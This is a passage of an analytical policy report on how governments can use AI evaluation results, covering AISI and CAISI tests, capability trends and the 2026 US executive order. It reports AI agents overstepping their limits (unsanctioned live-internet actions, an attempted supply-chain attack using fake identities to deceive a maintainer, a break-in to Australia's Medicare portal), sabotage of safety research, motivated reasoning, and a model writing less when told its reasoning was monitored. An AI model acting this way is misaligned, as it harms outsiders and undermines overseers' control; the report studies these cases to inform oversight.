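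Trials are more useful for calibrating cheaper tests. In 2025, models were already beating experts on written biology questions, but beginners who used them in a laboratory did only modestly better, if at all. An official who sees a similar score should not assume that beginners can now make a virus. One trial cannot show how the relationship between test scores and uplift will change as models improve. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models, give those models the same written tests each time, and see whether uplift rises with the scores.

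Legislators can also use results that are a year old, because laws take longer than that to write and are supposed to cover many models. Aguirre and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report the uplift their models provide. A small company could hardly afford a trial with hundreds of people, so it might make more sense for a government to fund a shared trial every year. One group could have the newest models, another the previous year's models and a third only the internet. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the older models had helped, and comparing the first and second would show how much a year of progress had added.

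## Unprompted behaviour in tests and incidents in the real world

Capability and safeguard tests mostly concern people who want a model to do harm, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. A user might give an AI agent an innocent goal, and the agent might break into someone's computer because doing so seems likely to achieve the goal. Banning malicious users would not prevent this, since the user has done nothing wrong.

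Researchers call a model's tendency to take harmful actions unprompted its propensity. To measure it, testers give the model a goal, leave a harmful route open and count how often the model takes it. A single success proves a capability, but propensity is harder to measure because it varies with the task, the instructions and the obstacles. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that statistical predictions from a test hold for tasks drawn from the same set as those tested, so a rate measured in one setting may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

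### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

The clearest public example comes from the British institute's own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on one of two simulated networks. As usual in its cyber tests, the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

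The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people trust and install. An agent running Mythos 5 mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise, submitted malicious code to it, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent kept this up for 34 hours. A bystander warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

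On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. No agent had tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems.

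AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding the intended scope. Other agents overstepped even with correct instructions. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI says in its account of the incident that the prompt specified which networks were in scope but not how agents could use the internet.

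Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why AISI was running such tests without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

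The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they ran, and design them on the assumption that a model may exceed its remit. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

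OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while the pause was in force. A government that relies on one institute can therefore lose some of its evidence just when a new model appears. Tighter controls may also make a test less realistic. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran a later network test with the internet off. This protects outsiders but denies the agent a resource that real attackers have. A configuration error in that test still gave the models more access to the simulated network than the testers intended.

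The 17 actions by Mythos 5 and the 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol are counts, not rates, as The Hacker News points out. AISI's report also gives the number of runs, which was 43 for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 (3 per cent), where it took both of its actions. The other five models had no recorded violations in 44 runs between them.

Even these rates are weak evidence for comparing the two models. AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions, and some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left for them, so the runs were not independent. The actions also differed greatly in seriousness. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), agents in four Mythos 5 runs made their own attack tools reachable from the internet, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Exposing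 tools in this way is much less serious than deceiving a maintainer.

### The same kind of attack in a simulation

In September AISI published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in which agents could attempt supply-chain attacks without reaching real targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The two percentages would be consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If there were 48 runs, the 95 per cent interval for Astra would be about 17 to 44 per cent.

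AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. In many runs Astra first asked whether it could attack, and an automated message left the decision to the model. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its written reasoning noted that the message had probably not come from a human. A human supervisor might have refused, so attacks could be less common in closely supervised work. AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the agents to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so vague instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour.

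OpenAI's tests found the opposite in realistic browsing and professional settings, where Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Both results could be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in office work and worse when trying to solve a hard hacking problem. OpenAI's tests are closer to what most customers do, but the company was testing its own product.

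### From a test rate to ordinary use

AISI has published three rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber tests, and they differ about fourfold. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for cheating, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal.

| AISI's test | Event counted | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise with internet access, July | At least one unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% |
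| Simulation, September | A complete supply-chain attack | 6.3% |
| Review of cheating, July | An attempt to cheat | 12.6% |

None of these figures is the rate in ordinary use. To estimate that, an official would also need to know how many tasks agents carry out, what share of those tasks resemble the test, and how often safeguards stop an attack. Suppose that agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, that one task in a million resembles AISI's simulation, that the model attacks in 30 per cent of those, and that safeguards stop nine attacks in ten. There would then be about two completed attacks a week. If one task in 10,000 resembled the simulation, there would be 30 a day. All these numbers are invented except the 30 per cent, which is roughly AISI's figure for Astra. The share of tasks that resemble the simulation affects the result just as much as that figure, and AISI's test was not designed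 to measure it.

A rate can also apply to only one point in a task. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the July incident from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. This is good evidence that the attack was not a fluke once the model had reached that point. But if only one run in 43 reached it, the chance of an attack over a whole run would be about 2 per cent.

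The configuration can matter as much as the model. MindStudio, a software vendor, writes that Astra pursued unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 simulated cyber challenges in one configuration and in 2 of 500 in a later one. I would not rely on a vendor's summary for the exact figures, but a fall from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent would mean that a test result soon stops being accurate for the product on sale.

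The public gets models with classifiers, so the rates AISI measured with altered safeguards probably overstate the danger from ordinary customers' agents. But developers and trusted partners sometimes run models without classifiers, and AISI's configuration is fairly realistic for those uses.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in a test if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that the model will behave better during the test than afterwards. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra result.

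Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The same month, AISI published tests of whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that Mythos Preview sabotaged the research in 7 per cent of cases in which it had to continue work already under way, compared with 0 to 4 per cent for the other models. The testers also measured whether the models could tell that they had not written the earlier part. They cautioned that the models' awareness of being tested might have affected the results,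 in which case the true rates could be higher.

However, AISI's technical report on the July incident, quoted by Willison, calls it uncertain how far the Mythos 5 agent recognised that it was acting against real people. At one point the agent concluded in its written reasoning that the site hosting the project was "genuinely real", yet it went on as if the developers were part of the exercise. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less cautious, telling The Indian Express that the two models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions".

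The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes a series of experiments the institute published in October. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to the attack and let it continue. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. In other runs they asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, and it often agreed that it would be but attacked anyway. The model also wrongly concluded in its reasoning that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model continue its task.

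If AISI is right, a model's statement that it thought it was in a test is weak evidence that it would have behaved better outside one, and evaluation awareness can either lower or raise the measured rate of bad behaviour. A model might hide bad behaviour because testers are watching, or attack more freely because it treats everyone it meets as part of a game. Officials therefore cannot assume that the true rate is always higher than the measured one.

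Testers can reduce the uncertainty by changing one clue at a time, as AISI did with the summary, and seeing whether behaviour changes. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, but this may not remain reliable. MindStudio reports that Astra wrote less about what it was doing when researchers told it that another AI was monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI cautioned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

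### The Australian Medicare portal

In late September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a real government website, the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files, and lists the case alongside others that began in tests. The agent reportedly got in on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the incident in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

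With earlier notice, officials could have fixed the weakness, checked other departments' systems for it and asked OpenAI to preserve its records. OpenAI launched Astra a week before the government heard about the break-in. Australia might not have been able to stop the launch, but it could have asked the company what had changed since June, or kept its agents off government networks until it answered. The government lost these options whether or not the agent did any lasting damage.

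A duty to report incidents would have shortened only part of this delay. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the break-in, depending on which day in August it did so, and the government heard 10 to 40 days after that. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have heard one to five weeks sooner, but still not before August. To discover such incidents sooner, a developer would have to monitor its agents as they work or search its records afterwards. AISI, by comparison, discovered its own incident within about three days of the first unsanctioned action.

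The duty to report should fall on the developer because victims often do not know that anything has happened. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three in which a model had reached real organisations' systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the activity. The report would also have to reach the right government. A rule that made OpenAI report only to American officials would have helped Australia only if those officials passed the information on.

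Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a reportable incident. A definition limited to actual harm would leave out AISI's July case, in which the attack failed, while a very broad one would make the important cases hard to find. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that shows the problem with a broad definition. Its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) lists the launch of Astra itself as an incident or hazard. Including launches may be useful to someone following the news, but it means the number of entries is not a count of things that went wrong.

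### Comparing incidents with tests

A single confirmed incident can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. The Medicare case showed that agents can break into computers outside simulations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar tasks its agents completed without trouble, so the break-in could be one in a thousand such tasks or one in a billion.

Anthropic's review is more informative because it includes a count of runs. Three in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate probably understates how readily the models overstep, since most of the runs may have had no internet connection and so no opportunity to do so. Irregular, the security company that ran the test environments, traced its customers' disclosures to one faulty evaluation scenario. The number of times that scenario was run would be a much better denominator. A government that sets up incident reporting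 should ask for this number, along with the model's version, its instructions and the safeguards in force.

A developer may report more incidents because it searched more thoroughly, not because there is more danger. Anthropic found its three cases because it looked for them, and a company that searched less thoroughly might have reported none. If governments punish developers for the number of incidents they disclose, they will discourage these searches.

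The simulated attacks by Astra closely resembled the real one in July, including the fake accounts arguing with accurate security reviews. AISI could repeat the simulation many times, test different models in it and change the instructions, none of which an investigator can do with the Medicare break-in. AISI concludes that past incidents are a valuable basis for tests, but calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

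Both kinds of evidence already justify some inexpensive measures, such as live monitoring of agents, better-sealed test environments and quick warnings to the owners of affected systems. The evidence is a weaker basis for withholding a model from the public. In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases, a developer or a tester was running the agents, so restricting the model's release would not have prevented the attacks. AISI concludes that harm may come from agents doing internal research. To reduce that risk, a government would need to know how companies use their models before release.

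## Trends measured across many models

A single test measures how capable one model is on one day. A minister planning a law, or a hospital replacing its old computers, also needs to know how soon models will reach a dangerous level of capability. An institute can estimate this only by giving similar tests to many models over several years. The time left before models reach that level is the lead time. If a measure takes longer than that to put in place, officials should already have started on it, or they need a faster one.

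### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, based on two years of tests of more than 30 models. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model, plotted the results by release date and drew a line through the best score so far, so weaker releases do not lower the line. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed 42 per cent.

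The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says ministers would use the report to inform policy decisions and guide their work with developers. It does not specify any decision or the level of capability at which the government would act. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the report is neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. It also says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak increased 40-fold "between model generations", but AISI got that figure by comparing two models, which is too few to establish a trend.

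The government promised to publish the report regularly. By late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no second edition, though the institute had published newer trends in separate posts.

### How fast cyber capabilities are growing

One of those posts, from May 2026, concerns the time horizon, a measure that AISI took from the nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a human expert would need, which may differ from the time the model takes. AISI estimates the length of each task in its set of short cyber tasks, then uses a model's results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

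AISI plots the horizons of the best models against time and fits an exponential curve to estimate how quickly they double. In November 2025 the estimated doubling time was eight months, which the Trends Report called an upper bound. In February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months.

Part of this change may come from the choice of period. The Trends Report describes progress since early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. If developers keep improving models in this way, the February estimate is the better guide to future progress. AISI also found that leaving out any one model moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

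By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Whether a law would be ready in time

A government may want a law in force before models reach a certain time horizon. If that horizon is *k* times today's and the doubling time is *d* months, models will reach it in *d* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* months. For example, an eightfold increase takes three doublings, or 3*d* months.

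| Threshold compared with today's level | Doublings needed | Months at 8 per doubling | Months at 4.7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 16 | 9.4 |
| 8 times | 3 | 24 | 14.1 |
| 16 times | 4 | 32 | 18.8 |

A law that takes 18 months would come six months before the eightfold threshold at the slower rate and about four months after it at the faster rate.

Officials can choose between these without knowing the precise doubling time. The law would be late if the doubling time is below six months, and AISI's estimates range from 4.1 to 5.0 months. It would still be late if progress slowed somewhat. For example, if the first doubling took 4.7 months and each later one took a fifth longer than the one before, models would reach the threshold in about 17 months.

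A sudden jump matters as much as a change in the rate. If a new model doubled the longest horizon tomorrow, only two doublings would remain, and the law would be late even at the slower rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were therefore important even if the trend later returned to its old pace.

Nobody knows exactly where a dangerous threshold lies, but moderate disagreement about it has a limited effect on estimates of when models will reach it. If two experts disagree by a factor of two about the threshold, their dates differ by only one doubling time, 4.7 or 8 months.

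A legislature can avoid some of the guesswork by passing an early law that gives ministers powers only once models cross the threshold. If progress is slow, the powers go unused for longer. A warning to network operators takes weeks, so it would arrive in time at either rate of progress.

### Where the trend becomes unreliable

AISI's short cyber tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, even with the low token limit, so models with time horizons of 20 and 200 hours might get the same score.

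AISI's low token limit probably makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of large token budgets. AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, and because success rates without a limit are too high to calculate a horizon.

Harder tasks would solve the first problem but interrupt the series, unless the institute also gave them to older models. In a comparison published in July 2026, AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could include earlier results. An institute needs to run old and new tasks together for a period, so that the series stays comparable and is informative about the strongest models.

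Even a well-measured trend may not continue. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and its forecasts for 2026 were too low. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every run they completed. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports the institute's statement that progress had exceeded its forecasts even though it kept raising them during the year.

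Some of that error may come from the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a router fault that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no human defenders. The models may therefore have faced an easier task than the one AISI made its prediction about, though GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test every time.

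The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. The absence of such evidence is a weak reason to expect the acceleration to continue. When two models solve a new test on every attempt, the test cannot measure how quickly their successors improve. AISI needs tests that the best models can only partly complete.

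Officials can still act on the direction of the trend without relying on its estimated rate. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The advice is sensible whether the doubling time is three months or eight.

A series based on release dates can also understate what existing models can do, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister about this in a letter published on 30 November 2026. The letter also warned that AI systems could speed up AI research in 2027. By OpenAI's figures, each of its researchers supervised AI work equivalent to nearly six eight-hour workdays per day, up from about half a workday at the start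 of the year.

If AI does speed up research, doubling times will become shorter than the table's estimates. But AISI's leaders admitted that they did not know when progress would accelerate or by how much, and shortages of computing power or training data could slow it. Many of their figures also came from the developers.

Lead time depends on trends in monitorability as well as capability. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another and block harmful actions. During AISI's pre-deployment tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make this possible (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A government that plans to rely on monitoring should therefore ask how soon it will be needed and how long it will keep working.

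### How far open-weight models lag behind

An institute can use the same tests to compare groups of models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. For each open model, the institute looked for a leading closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. It concluded that the two open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

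How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network called The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. Its lag on that network was therefore more than seven months, which is outside AISI's range.

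AISI gives the short tasks more weight because it has many more of them. It did little to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The results don't show how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were unusually large improvements on earlier models.

Attacks may also be cheaper with open models. AISI estimates that one full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. Extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, but when it does, average scores can overstate how far open models lag in what an attacker can achieve through repeated attempts.

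The gap between open and closed models can look wide or narrow, for example, depending on whether an official cares about reliable attacks or the first successful one. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI found that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 16 July 2026, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a set of 41 real flaws in browser software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76.2 per cent. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, about three months after AISI first reported a closed model doing so.

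### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models since September 2025. Its method for measuring how far they lag behind comes from school testing, with models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *b*, and the model's chance of completing the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>). CAISI finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

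In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would complete a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro would complete it half the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports both an overall score and separate cyber results. The overall score gives equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and natural science. This is reasonable for tracking general progress, but a government deciding about cyber attacks should look at the cyber results alone.

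| Model | Tester | What was compared | Similar closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Tests it chose itself | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
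| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The two institutes agree about GLM-5.2's cyber ability, which makes that estimate more credible. DeepSeek reported a much shorter lag for its own model, which shows why governments want independent tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and kept some of them secret, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers to the secret ones.

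CAISI's evaluations can also be criticised for mixing security with commercial rivalry. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to assess Chinese models, their adoption abroad and the state of international competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first evaluation, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and lists DeepSeek's prices and download figures beside its security weaknesses. In December 2025, CAISI published Kimi K2 Thinking's test scores along with its downloads and how far its answers agreed with Chinese government positions.

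Some of the security findings are serious whatever the motive for publishing them. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents based on that model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. A company choosing a model for its email system would find these results much more useful than the number of downloads.

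The comparison of safeguards can also mislead. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public. Part of the difference may therefore be between open and closed models, not between Chinese and American ones. A comparison with American open-weight models would help separate these two effects.

Some evidence suggests that CAISI does not just report what the administration would like to hear. In 2025 it found that an American model was 35 per cent cheaper than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. It also found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. Other governments would still find the security results easier to trust if CAISI published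 them separately from prices and politics.

### What restricting a closed model achieves

If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from most attackers for about that long. The period starts when the closed model is ready, so a government that takes two months to decide has two to five months left. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and defenders can use it best if they have access to the restricted model.

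The lag also affects how long a restriction should last. In the earlier worked example, restricting a model cost 15 and prevented a loss of 100 if the model was dangerous. Suppose both are spread evenly over two years, and an equally capable open model appears after six months. A restriction kept for the full two years still costs 15 but prevents a loss of just 25, so it is justified only if the probability of danger is above 60 per cent. If the government lifts the restriction after six months, the cost falls to 3.75 and the prevented loss is still 25, so the required probability falls back to 15 per cent.

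The early months are probably the most dangerous, because defenders have not yet repaired their systems. This strengthens the case for a short restriction. A government should get the repairs done before an open model catches up, and review the restriction when an institute finds that one has.

Governments could gain more time by persuading developers not to publish dangerous weights, but the leading open-weight developers in these comparisons are Chinese. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, but they could not delay the release.

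## Government decisions of 2026 and the evidence behind them

In June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary review of new AI models and, ten days later, forced two of them off the market. By then, Britain had published years of test results but had no law on frontier AI. Three questions apply to each of these decisions: what results existed and who held them, whether those results led to the decision, and whether the measure suited the problem.

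### How Mythos Preview led to an executive order

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over UK AISI's simulated company network. It also found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Trump administration had mostly opposed safety rules until then. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by 4 May it was considering a plan to have the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. The next day, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach.

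President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes it as a response to new models, particularly Mythos Preview. The order cites no test result, but UK AISI's findings were public, and Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks while officials developed their approach. Officials may also have had classified results. The evidence about Mythos Preview therefore very probably led to the order, though outsiders cannot tell which result mattered most.

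The evidence explains the order's terms much less well. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. In May, Trump nearly issued a version with a 90-day review, then withdrew it over concerns that it would hold American companies back in competition with China, according to Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. The final version allows up to 30 days for the review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, praised the change because companies could now comply without delaying a launch. He did not discuss what testers could learn in 30 days.

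How much they could learn depends on the test. In 30 days, a prepared team could run an existing network attack many times and read the transcripts, but could not complete an eight-week laboratory trial like the one in Massachusetts. The team would also need some of the 30 days to test any repairs. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, warns that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

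### What section 3 says

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up the review. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to provide for a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

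The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA but doesn't make clear whether the phrase means the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean the decision about each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both and objects that nobody outside could then catch the director's mistakes.

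A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government. The 30 days come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch. All of this is voluntary, and the section says it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

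NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has a minor role. The agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the system. But the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about the determination, and the order does not mention CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

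Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows what foreign hackers can do, so it is well placed to judge how much a model would help them. Secret benchmarks also stop developers from training their models on the answers. But the order could still have given a formal role to CAISI, which already had testing agreements with developers and could work in classified settings.

### Whether the order fits the finding

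The order addresses cyber attacks, the subject of the best evidence about Mythos Preview, and much of it concerns defence. The Treasury has 30 days to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, including covered models where appropriate. A successful attack in a test is enough evidence to justify defensive measures like these.

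Ferren doubts that they will work well. He argues that finding flaws is often easier than installing the repairs, which many schools and water companies struggle to do. The federal government has also cut its own cybersecurity workforce. Criminals may still find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords than to develop attacks with AI, in which case the order would do little about the most common attacks.

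The review has a larger gap, because it is only half of an if-then commitment. The order says that when a model crosses the threshold, the developer may give officials access to it, but not what should happen if officials then find something alarming. Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman asked for the framework to specify how companies would act on findings before releasing a model further.

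The order does not cover other risks. Bearman wanted the threshold to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI systems that speed up AI research. O'Brien wanted it to cover models that companies use internally and never intend to release. The summer's incidents strengthened his case, because in several of them developers or testers were running the agents themselves.

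Setting the threshold is also technically difficult. Nguyen points out that a model can look unremarkable in an isolated test and become a powerful cyber tool once someone connects it to other software. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, dangerous models will go unreviewed, and if it sets it too low, its few qualified testers will spend their time on harmless ones. Sacks wanted the review to apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities. That would save work, but a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review.

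### After the 60-day deadline

AI Central's *Reauthorized* reports that the order's first deadlines passed on 2 July without any public announcement that agencies had met them. The benchmarks and the voluntary framework were due on 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

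The White House briefed companies the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions said it did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

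Keeping the test tasks secret protects the test, but the benefit to the government of hiding the procedure is less clear. A developer that was not at the briefing cannot know how to take part, and Congress cannot check whether officials followed their own rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra was a covered model or what the government's testers thought of it.

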